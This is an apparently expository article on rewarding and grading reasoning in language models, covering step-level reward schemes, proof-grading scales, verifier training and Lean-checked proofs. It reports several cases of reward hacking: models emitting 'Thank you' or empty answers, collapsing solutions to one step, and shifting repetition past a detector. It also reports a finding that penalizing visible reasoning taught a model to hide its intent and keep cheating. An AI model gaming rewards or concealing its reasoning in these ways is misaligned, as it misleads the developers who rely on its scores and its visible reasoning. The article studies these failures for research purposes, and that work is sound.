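The final answer was a poor test of the reasoning. All 58 sound solutions had the right answer, but so did 59 of the 88 flawed ones, which gives a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 33%. A right answer raised the chance that the reasoning was sound from 40% to only 50%.

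The standard was strict because every step had to follow from the problem and the earlier steps, so some of the 59 may contain only recoverable errors. However, the annotators most often recorded logical fallacies and guesses. Guo and colleagues write that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions contain flaws, but in their table this is the share of right answers with *sound* reasoning. They also had no comparison group trained on steps, so the study doesn't show that outcome supervision caused the flaws.

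Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on final answers alone, and four annotators sorted its solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning into six types. Some flaws are harmless, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|. Others give the right answer by luck, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

In a *miracle step*, a model writes the right expression with nothing to support it. One problem was to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. It checked this pair only for n = 1 and concluded there were no others.

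To test whether the model already had the answer, Mang and colleagues made it answer without any working and collected 64 likely answers per problem. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. Across all problems, the rate was at least 33% on each of four benchmarks. In one of these, AIME 2024, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct answer only about 6% of the time. Either memorized answers or a good sense of which answers are plausible would explain the pattern.

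Larger models had the same problem on 32 selected questions. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Those rates would overstate the problem on ordinary questions, because the set includes only questions where every right answer from the small model had flawed reasoning. The models are also more than a year old.

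Mang and colleagues then trained the small model with a different reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, and a separate reward model used it to score the whole solution from 0 to 10. The table shows how many AIME 2024 problems the small model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

| Standard for a solution | Final-answer reward | Rubric reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
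| Right answer and sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became longer and more detailed.

Gemini also judged whether the reasoning was sound. It agreed well with human annotators and didn't favor the rubric-trained model. But over 1,024 attempts, even rare mistakes by the judge can make an unsolved problem count as solved. The reward model was less strict, since 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of rubrics from that of learning from a much stronger model, because nobody tested Gemini's scores without the rubrics.

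Rewarding a model's visible reasoning can also make the model less candid. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* that heavily penalizing a model for writing about cheating taught it to hide its intent and keep cheating.

### How summed step rewards go wrong

In reinforcement learning, the credit for a step usually includes the rewards for all later steps, since an early move may pay off only later. If step i gets a score of $r_i$ and later rewards count in full, the credit for step t in an n-step answer is

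$$G_t=\sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i$$

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this sum is the main reason training on step scores fails. Their alternative, called PURE, uses the minimum. If w is the step with the lowest score, then

$$G_t=\begin{cases}r_w & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get none. The table shows both rules applied to a nine-step answer from the training run, with three steps of thinking followed by six of attempted solution. The credits shown are those before the algorithm subtracts a baseline.

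| Step | Score | Credit, sum | Credit, minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The sum reinforces all the thinking and discourages every step of the solution, including steps 4 and 6, which scored well. The model can therefore raise its reward by thinking without ever solving anything. The sum also grows with the number of steps, so it rewards padding. With the minimum, a bad solution lowers the reward for the thinking that led to it, much as a wrong final answer would under outcome supervision.

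In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a softened minimum, which multiplies each score by a weight:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

They then sum the weighted scores as usual. With their setting of T = 0.1, step 7 in the example gets 82% of the weight and step 5 gets 15%.

They tested the rules on about 8,000 math problems, with a reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. Training with the sum collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the model averaged around 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Adding a reward for right final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. Training with the minimum was stable for more than 200 updates.

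| Base model | Before | Final answers | Step scores, minimum | Step scores and 10% final answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on step scores alone did about as well as training on final answers alone, and reached the same accuracy in roughly 30% of the updates. They report 49.3% for step scores on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five results average 48.3%. Combining the two kinds of score did best on all three models. The five-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is shaky because 4.5 of the points come from a single benchmark, AMC23. All the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate them.

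Scoring each answer by its lowest step score delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. With step scores alone, the number of right answers dropped sharply around update 270 while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Such an answer contains no false step, so its lowest score is high. The minimum covers only the steps that are present, so it can't penalize a missing one, which is a serious problem when every part of an answer must be right. Adding rewards for right final answers on 10% of the problems fixed this.

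Two other failures came from different parts of the method. In one version, the baseline penalized answers with more steps, and the model learned to write its whole solution as one step. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards and kept the final-answer check. At update 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the check accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving zero reward to repetitive answers didn't help much, because the model shifted to kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

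### Letting the outcome decide when steps count

Because final answers kept the step scores reliable in that experiment, later work relies more on final answers. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses step scores only when every answer in the group is wrong and the model would learn nothing from GRPO. Such groups are common. Before training, the smaller of the paper's two models failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one training set and 82.9% in a harder one.

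In those groups, the credit for a step is the sum of its own score and all later ones, as in the rule that made training collapse for Cheng and colleagues. VeriGate then subtracts the average credit of all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues tested the gate on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with this credit and with a simpler reward, the product of an answer's step scores.

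| Reward | Average over six benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Final answers only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only if all answers fail | 26.7% |
| Summed step credit, always | 21.7% |
| Summed step credit, only if all answers fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Compared with rewarding only final answers, both kinds of step score made the model worse when they were always applied and better when the gate restricted them. Using the gate mattered more than the choice of formula.

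The gains over final answers alone average 3.0 percentage points for this model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one, and more than two thirds of the 3.0 comes from one benchmark. The advertised gains of 20% and 12% are larger because they average the *relative* gains on each benchmark. A variant of GRPO without step scores reached 26.6% on the smaller model.

VeriGate's subtraction prevents one kind of reward hacking, because a trick that adds the same amount to the credit of every step in the group doesn't change any advantage. But while only some answers in the group use the trick, they still get higher advantages than the rest. The advantages in a group of failures also add up to zero, so some steps in wrong answers always get reinforced.

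Agrawal and colleagues also compared training on the product with VeriGate on a set of especially hard problems. Answers from the model trained on the product averaged 0.51 on the reward model used in training but 0.03 on a different one, while answers from the model trained with VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14. This is good evidence that training on the product led to reward hacking, but weaker evidence that VeriGate improved the reasoning, because each model got fewer than 2% of the problems right.

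Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, use the opposite gate. A wrong answer gets zero however good its reasoning looks, and a right answer gets

$$0.6+0.4\times\min\left(1,\frac{p}{4}\right)$$

where p is a judge model's rating of the reasoning from 1 to 5. Right answers therefore score between 0.7 and 1. The two gates help with different groups:

| Answers in the group | Final answers only | VeriGate | H²R |
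| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All wrong | No signal | Step scores | No signal |
| Mixed | Right or wrong | Right or wrong | Right or wrong, plus quality of reasoning |
| All right | No signal | No signal | Quality of reasoning |

VeriGate addresses the shortage of successes, while H²R can discourage correct answers reached through poor reasoning. A developer could combine them, though neither paper tests the combination.

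Tu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 105 problems and tested it on 46. It solved 45.7% with the gate, 41.3% with a softer gate that gave wrong answers some reward, and 39.1% without a gate. Without the gate, 34.2% of wrong answers got a reasoning score of 3 or more, which is more telling than the gate's leads of two and three problems. The questions are mostly proofs, so a judge model also decided which answers counted as right, using a human-written solution for reference, and the gate is only as reliable as that judge.

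Most of the improvement over ordinary training probably came from hints rather than the bonus for good reasoning. Each problem has three linked questions, and during training the model saw solutions to the first two while it worked on the third. When Tu and colleagues replaced these with solutions to an unrelated problem and kept the reward the same, three other models did about as well as with ordinary GRPO, so the bonus seems to have added little without useful hints.

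### Training a step checker on outcomes

Step labels are the expensive part of process supervision, and Fan and colleagues train a checker without them. Their method, TIPS, gives a model a finished solution and asks it to reason about the solution, label each step and judge whether the answer is right. The reward is 1 if this final verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. The model's own step labels don't directly affect the reward, but a checker that finds the false step is more likely to reach the correct verdict, so training can reinforce careful checking.

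Training this way on 3,200 solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. A 72-billion-parameter checker trained on step labels scored 78.3, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 without special training. Training raised a related model's step score by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it had to output the labels directly.

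Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the checker's reasoning Z reveals about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model's first reading R already contains:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

All terms are in bits. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome D after the first reading, the second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the checker's error rate $P_e$, and the third is the uncertainty about D that would remain even if the step labels were known. If both outcomes are equally likely after the first reading, the checker errs 10% of the time, and the third term is 0.1, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

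This guarantee is modest. The outcome is only right or wrong, so the bound can never exceed one bit, while naming the first false step among ten, or reporting none, can take about 3.5 bits. The strong ProcessBench result therefore depends on the model's existing reasoning habits as well as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got steadily better at predicting outcomes, but its step labels got worse after an early peak, which suggests it had found a shortcut for predicting outcomes.

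The bound also explains why TIPS helped less with agents. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, so even perfect labels for the steps it did take may not show whether it succeeded. TIPS raised three models' accuracy at finding the first error in agents' work by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points.

Miracle steps pose a further risk, because if a training solution reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, the outcome label trains the checker to accept it. Fan and colleagues tested TIPS on finding errors and on choosing among eight solutions. On the second task, it picked a right answer 73.3% of the time, up from 72.8% before training. They didn't use the checker's scores to train another model, whereas the developers of the proof-writing model DeepSeekMath-V2 did use theirs that way.

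### Rewarding steps that Lean accepts

Software such as Lean can check each step of a formal proof, so the step checker doesn't have to be a model. A Lean proof is a series of *tactics*, commands that each transform what remains to be proved, and Lean reports which tactics fail. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) turn these reports into rewards. In a failed proof, every tactic before the first error gets one fixed reward, $d_1$, and every tactic from the error onward gets another, $d_2$. In a successful proof, every tactic gets 1.

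The method adds the tactic's reward minus the group's success rate to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. If every proof in a group fails, the ordinary advantage and the success rate are both zero, leaving only $d_1$ and $d_2$, so the model can still learn to avoid its first errors.

The gains were small. The table shows the share of problems for which at least one of 64 attempts succeeded.

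| Model | MiniF2F, before | MiniF2F, after | ProofNet, before | ProofNet, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STP-Lean | 56.7% | 59.2% | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP | 57.2% | 57.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |

The "before" columns show the models without this training, so the differences include any improvement that outcome rewards alone would have produced. Kim and Yun report that tactic rewards beat outcome-only training in most settings.

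Even perfectly reliable validity labels don't measure whether a step is useful. Lean checks that a tactic is valid, but a valid tactic can split a proof into useless cases or leave the hard part untouched. The first-error rule can also penalize sound work. If a proof handles two independent cases and fails in the first, the rule marks every tactic in the second as an error too.

### Dense rewards for coding agents

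A coding agent may take dozens of steps before its tests run, and a failed test doesn't show which step caused the failure. *FLARE* (2026) trains a small model, based on Qwen3.5-4B, to rate each step as safe, trivially wrong or critically wrong, and to identify the type of error.

The labels for that model came from both failed and successful runs. For failed runs, a stronger process worked backward from the failed tests and a reference fix to the earliest step that caused the failure. For successful runs, it inserted an error, reran the agent from that point several times, and labeled the error critical if few of the reruns recovered. The explanations given to the small model were rewritten to use only what was visible at that step. Human experts and GPT-5 reviewed 608 of its diagnoses and found that 6.1% had the wrong severity.

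*FLARE* rewards each step according to how often runs succeeded from similar steps. Leaving out some adjustments, a safe step earns the relative increase in success over the average step, and a wrong step loses the relative increase in failure multiplied by the relative drop in success for its type of error. Suppose runs succeed 40% of the time from an average step, 50% from a safe one and 10% from one with a particular critical error. The safe step earns (0.5 − 0.4)/0.4 = 0.25, and the step with the critical error loses (0.9 − 0.6)/0.6 × (0.4 − 0.1)/0.4 = 0.375. *FLARE* averages these rewards over the run and adds 1 if the run passes its tests.

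| Benchmark | Pass/fail only | With step rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 42.0% | 44.7% |
| SWE-Compass | 24.1% | 28.5% |

The average rose from 37.8% to 41.2%. There are no error bars, and the flaws in SWE-bench's tests affect both columns, but the gain appears on all four benchmarks.

This doesn't contradict the failures of cruder dense rewards, because the design avoids several of their weaknesses. Every run that passes gets the full reward of 1 for passing, whereas Cheng and colleagues rewarded final answers on at most a tenth of their problems. Because the step scores are averaged, a run doesn't earn more reward just by having more steps. All the tokens in a run share one advantage, so training can't reinforce the planning while discouraging the coding in the same run. The step scores reflect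 how often runs recovered from similar errors, while the test pass rates that Li and colleagues studied could favor a program whose basic method was hopeless. Long tasks probably also produce more groups in which every run fails, which makes any extra signal more valuable.

Nobody has tested which of these features matters in reinforcement learning. The experiments that removed parts of the score covered only ranking runs and choosing examples to imitate. A fatal error also barely lowers the average. In the example above, a 50-step run with one critical error gets 0.2375 for its steps, compared with 0.25 for a run with none. This does little harm when a group contains both passes and failures, because passing is worth 1. But if every run fails, the step scores alone determine which failures are reinforced, however small the differences between them.

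## Grading mathematical proofs

Many proof problems have no final answer to check against a known one, so the grader has to judge the argument itself. Researchers use several marking scales, which treat a fatal error very differently.

### Marking scales and cut-offs

On a pass/fail scale, a proof gets 1 if it is complete and correct and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adds a score of 0.5 for a proof whose logic is sound but which has minor errors or omits details. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap still gets 0.

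Olympiad markers grade on a scale from 0 to 7 and give partial marks for progress toward a proof. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) gives the marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. The scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that a related polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and 2 for a lemma that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots. A proof whose only flaw is in the lemma can still get 5 points, although it doesn't establish the theorem.

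| Proof | Pass/fail | 0 / 0.5 / 1 | 0 to 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| One minor gap | Depends on the standard | 0.5 | 6 |
| Essential lemma flawed | 0 | 0 | Up to 5 |
| Stops after the counting argument | 0 | 0 | Up to 3 |

Researchers often turn marks out of 7 back into a share of problems solved, which requires a cut-off, and Ma and colleagues use several. Their annotators call a proof fully correct only if it gets 7, and nearly complete if it gets 4 to 6. But in one analysis they count a model as able to solve a problem if it scores 5 or more, and elsewhere they report the share of proofs that get 6 or more. If ten proofs got 7, 7, 6, 5, 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, the share counted as solved would be 20% with a cut-off of 7, 30% with a cut-off of 6, and 50% with a cut-off of 5.

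| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average mark, as a share of 7 | 51% |
| Share with 5 or more | 50% |
| Share with 6 or more | 30% |
| Share with 7 | 20% |

With a cut-off of 5, the USAMO proof with the flawed lemma counts as solved. Someone who needs to rely on the theorem should count only proofs that scored 7, plus any that scored 6 because of a gap an expert could certainly fill.

Graders can also use a pass/fail verdict to decide which proofs to compare on style. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) compares how concise or easy to follow two models' proofs are only if both proofs are correct. The paper found that models often write elegant-looking but wrong proofs when they can't solve a problem. Without the correctness requirement, these proofs would raise the ratings of weak models. The correctness test checks the final answer and then asks a model whether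 every step is justified. It judged 93.5% of 200 sampled solutions correctly, based on a stronger model's verdicts and a manual review of the disagreements.

### How far experts disagree

Even experts often disagree on partial marks. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test set called Trojan-Bench by taking reference solutions to the six USAMO problems of 2025 and inserting errors meant to lose a chosen number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts marked the 48 resulting proofs. Their marks were identical for 58% of the proofs, within one point for 85% and within two points for 94%.

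For competitions with pass/fail marking, Ospanov and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 90.4%. That figure comes from different proofs, and pass/fail marking makes chance agreement more likely. Two markers who picked marks at random would agree half the time on pass/fail but only one time in eight on a scale from 0 to 7. The comparison therefore doesn't show that pass/fail markers judge better. The Trojan-Bench figures do show that a one-point difference between two proofs is weak evidence that the higher-scoring one is better.

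Training can turn a one-point grading error into a strong signal. If four failed proofs all deserve a 3 and the grader gives one a 2, GRPO assigns an advantage of 0.58 to each of the other three and −1.73 to that one. Random errors of this kind partly cancel over many updates, but errors from a consistent preference, such as one for polished presentation, do not.

If the main result is the share of complete proofs, markers should spend most of their effort deciding whether a proof deserves a 6 or a 7. Similarly, when two of Ma and colleagues' experts differed by more than one point, they discussed the proof and had to agree exactly on whether it deserved a 0 or a 7. Differences within the 1 to 6 range mattered less.

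### What a reference solution and a marking scheme add

A grader with only the problem and the proof has to work out what a correct proof would need. A *reference solution* is one correct proof, and a *marking scheme* lists which steps earn points and which errors lose them. Ma and colleagues measured how much each helps. They collected 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems, had experts mark them, and then had several models mark them too. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3.

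| Supplied to o3 | Average error, in points | Average bias | Within one point of the experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5% |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the marking scheme. For DeepSeek-R1, a weaker grader, the reference solution alone made almost no difference. The model over-marked by an average of 2.58 points with neither aid, 2.45 with the reference solution, and 0.42 with the marking scheme.

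Without either aid, o3 over-marked the worst proofs the most, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. One of them, for a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition for undergraduates, relied on an inequality that fails for some of the numbers in question. With both aids, o3 found the error and gave the proof 1 point, but without them it called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. Ma and colleagues inspected the twenty largest disagreements of this kind and found that 80% involved proofs with a sophisticated presentation and a fundamental logical error, which are the proofs a strict grader most needs to reject.

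Some of the benefit comes from using the same scheme as the experts. When Ma and colleagues had the same model write new schemes from the same instructions, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points. A developer whose scheme differs from the one the human markers had in mind should expect the larger error.

The final system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both aids and takes the median of five marks. It still over-marked 10.8% of proofs by more than one point and under-marked 12.2%. Over-marking often happened because ProofGrader treated a fatal error as a missing detail. One proof by DeepSeek-R1 included a false claim that an expression is never negative. This error invalidates the whole argument, but ProofGrader gave partial credit as if only the justification were missing.

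Under-marking often happened when a model tried one approach, abandoned it and then wrote a correct proof. Human markers judged only the final argument, while ProofGrader also counted errors in the abandoned attempt and sometimes gave a correct proof close to zero. Those errors do not make the answer wrong, because the final proof does not depend on the abandoned attempt. A developer can reduce the problem by having the model submit a clean final version and marking only that.

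Ma and colleagues also tested whether marks out of 7 help to choose among proofs. For each of 29 problems, o3 wrote 16 proofs and a grader picked one. Human experts gave ProofGrader's choices an average of 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for the choices of a simple pass/fail grader and 4.62 for the best proof for each problem. A pass/fail grader gives the same mark to a nearly complete proof and a hopeless one, so it has no basis for choosing when every proof fails. These averages don't show how many of the chosen proofs were complete.

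Newer model graders still fall short of experts on Trojan-Bench. Ospanov and colleagues measure agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which penalizes large differences most and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two experts reached 0.76 with each other. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, or exceeded 0.53 without them. Of the four models examined more closely, three over-marked by about 1.4 to 2.2 points even with both aids. The faulty proofs are edited copies of correct ones, which may make them look right beside the reference. Agreement improved for some models when they had to defend each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then judge the defenses. For Gemini 3 Pro, kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.63.

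### Rewarding a grader for finding real flaws

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a language model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and also grades them. Shao and colleagues first trained a *verifier*, a reward model that reads a proof without a reference solution, lists its flaws and gives it 0, 0.5 or 1. They collected 17,503 problems from online archives of competitions, had a model write proofs, and had experts mark a sample. If the expert's mark is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier's reward is

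$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

as long as its response has the required format. If the proof deserves 0, the verifier earns 1 for a mark of 0, 0.5 for a mark of 0.5, and nothing for a mark of 1.

This reward depends only on the mark, so a verifier can get it while listing flaws that don't exist. Suppose a proof fails because of a false lemma in step 9. A verifier still gets the full reward if it misses the lemma, reports a nonexistent sign error in step 3 and gives the proof 0. The mark is right, but anyone who follows the criticism will change a correct step and leave the false lemma in place.

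Shao and colleagues fixed this with a second check, which they call *meta-verification*. Experts rated how accurate the verifier's criticisms were and whether they justified the mark. A meta-verifier learned to give the same ratings, and the verifier's reward became

$$R_V=R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating from 0 to 1. The verifier that invents a sign error now gets 1 × 0 = 0. On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave these ratings as well as the reward, so part of the rise may come from the verifier adapting to its judgments.

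Meta-verification checks flaws that the verifier has stated, which is easier than finding them, but it can't reveal a flaw that the verifier never mentioned. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues stopped using human marks and had the verifier examine each new proof many times. If meta-verification confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof got 1. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment. Still, when every analysis misses the same flaw, this procedure labels the proof correct and trains the next verifier to accept it.

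### Rewarding the proof and an honest assessment of it

When Shao and colleagues asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found errors. They therefore trained the proof writer, or *generator*, on both tasks. If the response has the right format, its reward is

$$R=0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z$$

Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's mark for the proof. $R_Z$, the reward for the self-assessment, is the accuracy of the generator's own mark multiplied by the quality of its stated reasons, as in the verifier's reward. The table assumes that an accurate self-assessment also gives good reasons.

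| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Gives itself 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Gives itself 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | Gives itself 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Fatal error | Gives itself 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | Gives itself 1 | 0 |

A response that admits a fatal error in its proof earns some reward, but always less than a correct proof. It also earns less than a proof with minor errors, which gets at least 0.38 even if its self-assessment is worthless. The generator therefore gains most by finding and fixing its own errors before it submits the proof. When every proof in a group has a fatal error, the reward favors the responses that admit it. This avoids the usual problem with partial credit, which is that the failed proof that looks best gets the highest reward. However, GRPO still reinforces the failed proof along with the honest assessment that follows it.

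Shao and colleagues then ran the model on three competitions with a large search. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses. Human experts marked the final proofs, so the results don't rest on the verifier's scores.

| Competition | Points | Problems fully solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
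| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 83.3% | 5 of 6 |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 73.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Putnam 2024 | 98.3% | 11 of 12 |

The model scored at gold-medal level in both olympiads, and its Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beat the best human score of 90. Under all-or-nothing marking, its score falls to 67% on the Chinese olympiad and 92% on the Putnam. On problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

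### A smaller recipe

DeepSeekMath-V2 has 685 billion parameters, and its training needed expert marks at several stages. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters without building a new verifier. The model first learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, including incorrect ones. It was then rewarded according to the marks that an existing model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave its finished proofs. GPT-OSS-20B marked them using schemes from 0 to 7, which Gemini 3 Pro had written for each of about 5,000 problems.

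The results are average marks from Gemini 3 Pro on two sets of olympiad-style problems. ProofBench is the set that Ma and colleagues built.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| The same, with repeated refinement | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9% | 60.6% |

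Imitation accounted for nearly all of the single-attempt gain on IMO-ProofBench, while reinforcement learning added 11.6 percentage points on ProofBench. The small model matched the much larger one only by combining and refining many attempts, which took about 22 times as much text per problem as a single attempt. These scores, too, are average marks, not the share of proofs that were complete.

Like other partial credit, this reward can favor a proof with a fatal error. Qu and colleagues suggest tightening the penalties as training goes on, which would keep the early signal and move the goal toward complete proofs. They also had an experienced evaluator check a sample of proofs for reward hacking. The evaluator found no clear evidence of it and agreed on most problems with Gemini 3 Pro, the grader used for evaluation, though Gemini sometimes gave slightly higher scores. Their scores differed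 widely on one olympiad problem because the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps in a long calculation. This check provides less evidence about GPT-OSS-20B, the grader used in training.

### What Lean guarantees

A proof in Lean is code, and a small program called the *kernel* checks it. The kernel accepts a theorem only if every inference follows from the rules of Lean's logic and from stated axioms, which are assumptions that need no proof. It has no use for partial marks, and elegant writing can't hide a gap from it. (Its verdicts on single tactics can also serve as rewards, as Kim and Yun showed.)

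A striking example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the non-trivial zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers lie on a single line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, with no paper. The code runs to about 17 million lines.

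Nobody could grade such a proof by reading it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) counts 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, lemmas and other units of code) on which the main theorems depend. If each declaration contained an opportunity for error, and a reader had a small, independent chance of missing each error, that chance would have to be below about one in 150 million for the whole check to be 99% reliable. A proof-checking kernel applies the same rules every time, so its risk doesn't build up like this. A bug in the kernel could still affect any number of steps at once, but checking the proof with separately written kernels reduces that risk.

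The day after the release, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, they answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release.

1. **Does the formal statement say what the theorem says?** Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded it to suit his proof.
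2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **Does the code prove that exact statement?** The communities put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that it matches the theorem Alpöge proved.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

Rubinstein ran his own check and also confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because anyone can declare a new axiom in Lean, and a proof that assumes its own conclusion as an axiom would compile.

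Software can do most of this work, but people who understand the mathematics need to answer the first question, whether the formal statement matches the intended one. The kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement. The twin prime conjecture is that for every number N there is a larger p such that p *and* p + 2 are both prime. A careless translation might instead require a larger p such that *if* p is prime, then p + 2 is prime. Any larger number that isn't prime satisfies this, because the "if" part is false. Lean would accept a valid one-line proof of this statement, but the proof would not establish the twin prime conjecture.

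The Riemann hypothesis has a vetted formal statement, even though it has no proof yet. When a new theorem is translated into a formal language, someone has to compare the translation with the original, including every definition it uses. Mistranslation is a greater risk if a model translates the problem and is also rewarded for proving it, since the easiest way to succeed may be to write a translation that is too weak. Developers can prevent this by choosing the formal statement before training and not letting the model change it.

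A formal check also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Two days after the release, Rubinstein posted the second version of a guide to the argument, written with the help of AI models. The 265-page guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians who only need the result can rely on the Lean proof now, but those who want to use its ideas will have to wait for a readable account. A proof written in readable prose can explain why a theorem is true, but it may contain errors. Torres reports that around the same time, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that aimed to prove the same hypothesis, and that within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

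### Pseudo-formal proofs

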